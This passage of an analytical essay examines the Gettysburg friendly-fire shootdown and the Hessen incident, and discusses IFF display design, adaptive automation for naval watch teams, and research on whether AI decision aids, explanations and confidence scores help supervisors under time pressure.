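TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, and the remedy depends on which happened. If nobody heard a call because people were talking on several circuits, a flashing message on the weapons console would help. If someone heard it and continued the engagement, the crew needs a rule about who must act on such a call. The accounts do not record who on Gettysburg heard which calls.

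The cruiser answered to the strike group's staff, where the battle watch captain runs the watch on the admiral's behalf. Ships normally look to the air defence commander to correct a wrong engagement, but that night the air defence commander was on the ship making the mistake, so the staff's role mattered more than usual. The investigation found that the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order a break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of it.

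The public accounts do not give the battle watch captain's reasons. Investigators described informal and ineffective communication between the group's commanders, which could have left an officer unsure of what was happening. Business Insider also mentions confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. An officer who thinks more missiles are coming has reason to hesitate before ordering the group's main air-defence ship to stop firing, but this applies only to the broad orders, not to breaking the engagement against a single track.

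The Navy's code word "Bittersweet" may have encouraged people to wait. It warns of possible friendly fire, according to Air Force Times, but does not by itself require a ship to stop the engagement, so people can report a suspicion up the chain of command and expect someone senior to decide. If a ship had to break off the engagement against the suspected track immediately, and could resume only when the tactical action officer confirmed the target, the warning would take effect before the discussion ended.

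Most of the five-minute delay could not have changed what happened to the two jets, because both launches took place within the first two minutes. The route from the aircrew to the weapon had to be much faster than that. If it takes r seconds to recognise the mistake, the message passes through n people who each need t seconds, and the next launch comes G seconds after the first, an order prevents that launch only if

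r + n × t < G.

Suppose that r is 15 s, t is 15 s and G is 60 s. A message that passes through a controller, the battle watch captain and the cruiser's tactical action officer takes 60 s, which is too late. If the controller can speak directly to the person with the stop control, the message takes 30 s, because only the controller adds a delay. Each extra person may also fail to hear the message or pass it on. If each person succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a message relayed by three people gets through only about half the time.

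According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the shot at the second jet. He had the authority, but the launches were about a minute apart, so he could have used it only if someone had told him almost at once. A stop order after launch also had little chance of saving the first jet, whose crew did not know they were the target until the missile turned, so someone had to question the identification before the ship fired.

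Software could remove most of the delay. If one unit labels a track friendly while another is engaging it, the system could immediately alert both units and show the conflict beside the firing control. It should not cancel the shot automatically, because data links also spread wrong labels. The ship would then fail to shoot down an enemy missile mislabelled as friendly.

### Was the decision to shoot wrong?

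The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situational awareness, that earlier decisions within and beyond his control had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover.

Good evidence supports the first finding. According to The Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. The accounts do not list them, but speed may have been one. Jets preparing to land on a carrier usually slow to 250 knots (about 129 m/s) or less, under half the speed given earlier for a Houthi cruise missile. Hodges also knew that strike jets had taken on defensive duties, so he had reason to ask which of them were still flying. The investigation found that people across the group had enough information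 and time to prevent the shooting.

However, the captain did not necessarily know everything that was known on the ship. Some of the information was on other screens or known to sailors who had just gone off watch. Judging him against all of it makes sense for deciding responsibility, because a captain is responsible for knowing the state of the ship, and the investigators held that he could have understood and mitigated the defects beforehand. It is less useful for preventing a repeat, because a new captain with the same screens, the same uninformed watch team and the same belief that the jets had landed could easily make the same decision.

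The equipment faults were serious but probably not enough to cause the engagement on their own. According to TWZ, working IFF would have identified the jets despite the poor planning. But a crew that knew its IFF was failing could have radioed the carrier to ask who was still in the air. Nobody told the new watch about the failures, and TWZ reports that the crew did not properly report them up the chain of command. These were failures of command and routine, and the interface made them worse by not clearly distinguishing a broken source from a working one.

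Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing red flags, not voicing concerns, and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Patriot crews in 2003 relied on screens that labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, whereas Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown" and the crew inferred that they were missiles. The crew trusted the absence of a friendly reply, and this is harder to recognise as reliance on a machine than following a machine's recommendation is.

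Limited training contributed to all of this. A staff member told investigators that the two-day exercise left no chance to discover that something did not work and try another way. A longer exercise might have revealed that the cruiser and the air wing could not reliably identify each other. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and low proficiency. Fatigue may also have played a part, though the accounts do not record how long people had been awake or on watch.

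The Navy redacted the disciplinary measures. Air Force Times says that Hodges was relieved of his post in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour. Both can be right, because the Navy also uses "relieved" for ordinary handovers. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) reports that he had commanded the ship since February 2023 and handed over at a ceremony on 30 January. These accounts do not show whether the Navy punished him.

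### The German frigate Hessen

Ten months earlier, in February 2024, the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. If the fault was in the radar that guides the missiles, it had the same effect as breaking the engagement after launch. The crew did not choose that result, and the same fault could have left the ship defenceless against a real attacker.

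A drone also has no crew aboard to see a missile turn towards it and call out on the radio. Its operators may be thousands of kilometres away, with no direct voice circuit to the ship. Hessen was in the Red Sea for a European Union mission, so an American who noticed the mistake would probably have had to reach the ship through a second chain of command. Identifying an aircraft before firing is therefore even more important when it is uncrewed.

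The Hessen incident also shows that counting aircraft lost understates the problem. Across the two incidents, crews mistakenly decided to fire at three American aircraft but shot down only one. To learn how well its supervisors judge targets, a navy should investigate misses as thoroughly as hits.

### Repairs and retraining

Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem extended well beyond Gettysburg and its class. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, which revealed faults in the Aegis software. In December 2025 an official said the repairs were still in progress.

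The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under its centre for surface and mine warfare. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from accidents reach future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. A senior official said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had addressed everything that can happen.

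Repairing the IFF makes this failure less likely, but a crew whose IFF fails in some other way would still need to see that it had failed. Officials publicly described corrected software and better training, but they did not mention a display that would show such a failure.

### What a display should show about its own sources

The earlier calculation gives a precise reason for showing whether a source is working. If a is the share of friendly aircraft that currently answer, and a missile never answers, then the lack of an answer multiplies the odds of a missile by

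1 / (1 − a).

A missing reply raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile 50-fold when 98 per cent of friendly aircraft answer, but only 1.7-fold when 40 per cent do. A supervisor who sees "no reply" without knowing this share, a, cannot tell which case applies. The display should therefore estimate a and show it next to the missing reply.

One way to check whether IFF is working is to see how many aircraft already known to be friendly are answering. If the carrier has five jets in the air and the cruiser is receiving replies from two, the display could show "no IFF reply; 2 of 5 friendly jets answering" beside an unknown track. A small sample can mislead, because even if the true reply rate is 40 per cent, three out of three jets will answer about 6 per cent of the time. Repeated queries and built-in equipment tests would make the estimate more reliable.

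The display has to show whether the particular function that identifies aircraft is working. A single "Link 16 connected" light would not have been enough on Gettysburg, because the position reports were still faulty at the time of the launches, more than two hours after the three-hour outage had ended. Several other display items would address the mistaken beliefs of that night.

| What the display shows | Mistake it could prevent |
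|---|---|
| Seconds since each source last gave a fresh reply | Treating old data as current |
| Number of aircraft launched minus number landed, supplied by the carrier | Believing that all friendly aircraft are aboard |
| Sectors with reduced radar coverage, and tracks first seen after it returned | Taking a jet that was already in the air for a newly launched missile |
| Tracks on which two units disagree about identity | Firing at an aircraft that another ship has identified |
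| Known faults that the incoming watch has not yet acknowledged | Losing knowledge of a fault at a change of watch |

The age of a reply matters because a jet at 250 knots travels almost 4 km in 30 s. If the screen still shows a reply from 30 s ago, it may show a friendly symbol over empty sea and an unidentified track 4 km ahead of it.

The aircraft count is probably the easiest item to provide and might have helped most. It needs no radar or IFF, and the carrier can pass it by voice if the data link is down. If the count had shown three jets still in the air, three unknown tracks approaching the carrier would have looked far less like an attack. The count has to come from the flight deck, because a count the cruiser worked out from its own tracks would fail whenever those tracks did.

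Designers should not rely on a general warning lamp. Gettysburg's IFF failed so often that the lamp might have been lit much of the time, and operators might have learned to ignore it, as the operator on Stark did with his missile alarm. Information beside the track appears only when someone is judging that track. The strike group's staff should also receive a copy of the fault list, so that they could delay a strike or assign another ship to identify the returning jets.

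When the display shows the faults, a crew that holds fire on unknown tracks will sometimes fail to shoot at an attacker. In the earlier example, 16 of every 100 tracks that give no signal would be missiles even when the crew knows about the faults and the returning jets. The display should therefore also suggest the fastest check that does not use the failed source, such as a voice call to the carrier. During the call, the crew can prepare the engagement without firing, so that less time is lost if the track is a missile.

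## Dividing the work as the attack grows

A watch team that can check every track on a quiet patrol will fall behind in a raid. With adaptive automation, the system takes over some of the work when it detects that the operator is overloaded. Alternatively, the supervisor can decide before the attack which kinds of track the system will handle. AI aids that rank threats or recommend weapons could help with either approach, if their advice saves more time than it takes to read.

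### Splitting the work by track

In the 2000s, Tjerk de Greef, Henryk Arciszewski and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO built adaptive automation into a simulated naval combat system. They divided the work by track, and de Greef and Arciszewski explain why in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*. Every track needs identifying, so giving the computer the whole task of identification would give it the hard cases as well as the easy ones. Dividing the work by track lets the computer identify the airliners while the officer handles the unknown jet.

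The computer assesses every track continuously, including those the officer is handling, and stores its conclusions separately from the officer's. This allows four levels of automation.

| Level | What the system does with a track |
|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its own assessment if the officer asks |
| CONSENT | Alerts the officer when the two assessments differ |
| VETO | Acts on its own assessment and tells the officer, who can intervene |
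| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely |

The name CONSENT is confusing because at this level the system only flags a disagreement and does not request approval as it would in management by consent.

The system changes the level by itself, but only within limits that the user has set in advance. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) calls these limits working agreements. A captain might, for example, let the system identify airliners at the SYSTEM level but never go above CONSENT for firing at aircraft. The designers did not rely on officers to ask for help, because an overloaded officer would probably neglect that extra task.

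The system can also step in on a single track, even when the officer has plenty of time, if the track crosses a critical range. For instance, it may step in if an aircraft is still unidentified at a set distance or nobody has engaged a hostile missile. This is meant to help officers who are distracted or have dismissed a track as unimportant, as Stark's team did with the Iraqi jet.

### Estimating the officer's load

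De Greef and Arciszewski estimate the officer's load from the demands of the task and from signs that the officer is falling behind. The demands are the number of tracks, how often the officer must switch between them, and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile. Signs of falling behind include slower responses to the system's signals and a growing number of differences between the officer's assessments and the computer's.

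Response time was a poor trigger by itself. *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) applied it to recordings of Dutch warfare officers. One officer took 32.9 s on average to respond to a signal. The proposed trigger was 35.9 s, the average plus one standard error, and 7 of the officer's 21 responses in one scenario exceeded it. A standard error measures uncertainty in the average rather than variation among individual responses, so an ordinary slow response could set off the trigger. There were also long stretches without signals, when response time could not be measured.

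Response times also reveal an overload only after it has begun. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore proposed projecting each track's course forward to estimate how many tracks will enter the officer's sector in the next few minutes.

Counting disagreements carries a different risk, because an officer who has noticed something the computer missed will also disagree with it, as Michael Riley might have done over the Silkworm. If the system treated this disagreement as a sign of overload, it could take tracks away from the officer when the officer's judgement was most valuable. Counting only disagreements the officer has not yet reviewed would reduce the risk.

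### What the Dutch experiments found

In one experiment, 18 students defended a simulated ship with 9, 19 or 34 tracks nearby, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload from 1 to 5. The ratings rose with each increase in tracks (p < 0.001), so track counts predict how busy people feel. But the total and the number of hostile tracks rose together, so the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

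In another experiment, four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes. They performed better with adaptive automation than without it, and reported the same workload and trust either way. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

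That is a large gain in efficiency for people who knew the job, but a team can process tracks faster without judging them more accurately. Eight people are also too few to rule out side effects. A problem that affects one officer in ten has a 43 per cent chance of affecting none of the eight.

In the runs without adaptive automation, participants responded more slowly and left more tracks unidentified in the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare scenarios. Yet they did not report a higher workload, so a system that relied on officers to report overload would not have helped them. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the participants had kept the work comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something further out. One participant admitted that his workload rating should have been 5 for much of the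 time, because he had not finished the work.

The warfare officers also left more signals unanswered than the assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers were concentrating on the difficult tracks, as they had been trained to do. A backlog can therefore indicate good priorities as well as overload.

### A raid of twelve tracks

A rule chosen before the attack can divide the work without an estimate of load. For example, the supervisor might delegate every fast, low, inbound track to the system and keep the ambiguous ones.

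Suppose twelve tracks need a decision within 60 s, the time available against the slower missile in the earlier example. Suppose also that a human check takes 10 s and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. The supervisor can then check six tracks. The system decides the other six, firing on a track if the probability that it is an attacker is above one in three. This is the threshold when a missed engagement does twice the harm of a false one. The last column of the table gives the expected harm if nobody checks the track, with the harm of one false engagement as the unit.

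| Track, in order of detection | What the sensors show | Probability of an attacker | Expected harm if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, on an air route, civilian code | 2% | 0.04 |
| 2 | High, valid encrypted IFF reply | 1% | 0.02 |
| 3 | Climbing from a shared airfield, no answer by radio | 20% | 0.40 |
| 4 | Medium altitude, off the air routes, flying past the ship | 10% | 0.20 |
| 5 | Medium altitude, inbound at 130 m/s, no IFF reply | 30% | 0.60 |
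| 6 | Fast, low and inbound | 90% | 0.10 |
| 7 | Slow, low and inbound, the size of a drone | 60% | 0.40 |
| 8 | Slow and low, either a drone or a helicopter | 40% | 0.60 |
| 9 | Fast, low and inbound | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | Low, inbound at 180 m/s along the strike jets' return route, no IFF reply | 50% | 0.50 |
| 11 | Fast, low and inbound | 97% | 0.03 |
| 12 | Fast, low and inbound | 98% | 0.02 |

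Without any checks, the expected harm is 2.96. The next table compares four ways of choosing the six tracks. In the adaptive case, the officer starts checking tracks in order of detection. After 20 s, the system detects the backlog and takes over the fast, low, inbound tracks, while the officer continues through the rest in the same order.

| Rule | Tracks the supervisor checks | Expected harm from the other six |
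|---|---|---|
| In order of detection | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.60 |
| Most threatening first | 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1.86 |
| Delegate the fast, low, inbound tracks and the clearly identified ones | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 0.26 |
| Adaptive, with the system stepping in after 20 s | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 1.30 |

Checking the most threatening tracks first does worst here, because the supervisor uses four of the six checks to confirm obvious missiles. Let F and M again be the harm of a false and a missed engagement, and let p be the probability that a track is an attacker. A check is then worth the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F, which is greatest when p equals F / (F + M), the threshold for firing. The supervisor should therefore first check the tracks on which the system is closest to changing its decision.

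The adaptive system does poorly only because it reacts late. If it had forecast the raid and taken over the clear tracks before the first check, the supervisor would have had time for the same six checks as under delegation.

These results depend on letting the system fire without approval. In semi-automatic mode, the ship holds fire on every unchecked track, so the supervisor must check even the obvious missiles. Checking the most threatening tracks first then leaves an expected harm of 2.06, compared with 7.66 for checking only the ambiguous ones. The higher figure applies when a captain delegates a class of tracks but forgets to authorise fire at it.

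A delegated class can also include a friendly aircraft. If track 10 is a damaged jet and its pilot speeds up to 220 m/s, it counts as fast, low and inbound, and passes to the system. The supervisor now has a spare check and could use it on that jet, but only if the display makes the jet stand out from the missiles. Excluding the strike jets' return route from the class would keep the track with the supervisor, but would delay fire at any missile that came along the same route.

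Delegation by class doesn't limit the supervisor's share either. If an enemy sends twenty slow drones, all twenty tracks fall in the class that the supervisor has kept. The crew then needs another rule, such as passing half of them to a second officer, or an adaptive system that detects the backlog.

The assumed 10 s per check may be too short. The Dutch officer averaged 33 s, and at that rate the supervisor would finish only one check in 60 s, though some of the officer's time probably went on other work.

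### AI aids for ranking threats and choosing weapons

AI tools could supply better probabilities for choosing which tracks to check. They could also help choose weapons, a problem in which the number of possibilities grows very quickly. If each of eight interceptors can go to any of twelve targets, there are about 430 million possible assignments. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which studies the use of large language models for this job, notes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

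The AI work closest to operational use is done ashore. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*, specialists download data from ships' missions and use AI to update the software that helps Aegis separate threats from other tracks. The company, which has an interest in the claim, says this now takes hours instead of weeks. The AI does not advise anyone during a fight, but after an update a crew could find that the system classifies a familiar kind of track differently.

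Tools that would advise a watch team are at an earlier stage. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) describes Iris, a Rebellion Defense prototype meant to work with Aegis, predict what tracks will do and assign weapons to them. The company planned tests on two ships in 2026, while a Navy official said only that the service was pursuing testing plans. One proposed function would flag contradictions, such as an object that identifies itself as an airliner but is much smaller and slower than one. That would give the supervisor a specific fact to check, which is more useful than a threat score alone when there are only a few seconds to decide.

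Lockheed Martin has also demonstrated a suite built on its CommandIQ software in a laboratory, using live data from the Aegis system on Guam. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, reports the company's statement that the suite examined hundreds of tracks, recommended responses and met all the demonstration criteria. A buyer would need to know how many of the recommendations were wrong and whether operators caught the errors.

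Official plans are more ambitious. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a new Department of the Navy strategy calls for large language models and AI agents on warships that can work when communications fail. The strategy's main measure is the time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation. If a programme applied that measure to single engagements, every human check would count as a delay, including one that stopped the ship from firing on a friendly jet. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) describes AI that would recommend courses of action to commanders in fleet headquarters, who usually have longer to decide than a ship's watch team.

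In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was inviting bids for software to analyse space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A five-second delay would leave a ship 6 of the 11 seconds it had to decide about the fastest missile in the earlier example.

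The best-publicised trial, an American exercise called DASH 3 in September 2025, did not involve air defence. AI tools and military personnel proposed plans for problems such as re-routing aircraft or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that the tools took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's.

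The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and that the winning company had reworked all the briefing data so its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. If errors were independent, even a 97 per cent success rate would leave a 31 per cent chance of at least one bad recommendation among twelve.

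Faster machines can also give operators more to read. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the previous exercise, machines answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. A planner may welcome that many options, but a tactical action officer with 10 s per track can use only one or two.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

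An explanation is supposed to help people tell good advice from bad. Researchers seldom check whether it does, judging by the title of a 2025 review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. When the advice contradicted their first choice and came without an explanation, the baseline time they spent on it was about 4 s in the statistical model. Highlighting the relevant data multiplied this time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written explanation by 4.0. The last column of the table adds the extra seconds to the 10 s check in the raid.

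| Form of advice | Time spent on it | Tracks the supervisor could check in 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 s | 6 |
| Highlighted data | 7.6 s | 4 |
| Bar chart | 12.8 s | 3 |
| Text | 16.1 s | 2 |

Trained officers with a familiar layout would probably read faster, but an explanation still has to improve each check enough to make up for the checks the supervisor no longer has time to do. If a quick check without an explanation removes only 70 per cent of a track's expected harm, six quick checks on the ambiguous tracks remove 1.89 units. With highlighting, the supervisor can check the four tracks with the most expected harm, which removes more than 1.89 units only if each check is over 90 per cent effective. Three perfect checks with a bar chart would remove 1.70 units, and two with text would remove 1.20, so neither could match the six quick checks in this raid.

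People may also skip the explanation when they most need it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the study, people spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. A supervisor who mistakes a returning jet for a missile, and sees the system do the same, is therefore unlikely to read the evidence against that identification. With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, but the AI alone was right in 73 per cent of cases.

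*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the form of the explanation changed how much people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. Advice also takes time even when it doesn't change a decision. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who already strongly agreed with the AI and didn't change their answer still spent a median of 2 s on its recommendation. Across six tracks, that adds up to 12 s, which is longer than one whole check.

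Time pressure may make people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people assessing medical images, an index of dependence on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017), and professional experience reduced this dependence. Military education may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets the target identification task from the nine-country survey described earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of similar members of the public. However, the cadets were volunteers answering a survey, and the researchers could not prove that training caused the difference.

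A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation, but it helps only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 of every 100 tracks scored at 90 per cent are attackers. Real attacks are too rare for a crew to verify this. An observer would need to see at least 59 calls, all correct, to rule out at the 5 per cent significance level that a system claiming 99 per cent is right only 95 per cent of the time. Simulated attacks can provide enough cases, but they test the score only against weapons the designers already know. In the raid, the system could use its scores to choose which tracks to send to the supervisor without displaying the scores, so they would take no time to read.

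### Objections and replies

Many officers would worry first about being surprised when the system takes over tracks during a fight. An officer may believe that a track is still under human control when it isn't, or the officer and the system may each leave it to the other. The working agreements partly address this by setting out in advance how far the system can go, and the display can mark who holds each track. Passing tracks back and forth would still cause confusion. To limit this, the model in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) accounts for the overhead of switching before it reallocates a task. On a ship, the system might take over when the officer is six tracks behind but return work only when the backlog falls to two. Even with these measures, changing firing authority unannounced would be unsafe because it would invite mode errors.

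Officers who see only the difficult tracks may also lose practice, and would not build up the feel for ordinary traffic that Riley relied on. Adaptive automation has an advantage here because it returns the routine work when things are quiet. Class rules can do the same if the captain activates them only when a raid is likely. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, wants crews ready to fight without their AI, and tools that run on the ship's own hardware, since an enemy may cut its communications. Regular drills with the aids switched off would meet the first demand, but they take hours from crews who already work six hours on and six hours off for weeks.

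The objection to opaque recommendations is harder to answer because the supervisor has no time to read a full explanation. The interface could show the evidence without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of aids for medical emergencies, cites earlier findings that people engaged more deeply with an AI's explanation when they did not also see its recommendation. Fast contacts leave no time for this, so the crew has to test the system beforehand on recorded tracks of friendly jets with dead transponders, and define the class of contacts delegated to the system so that such tracks stay with the supervisor.
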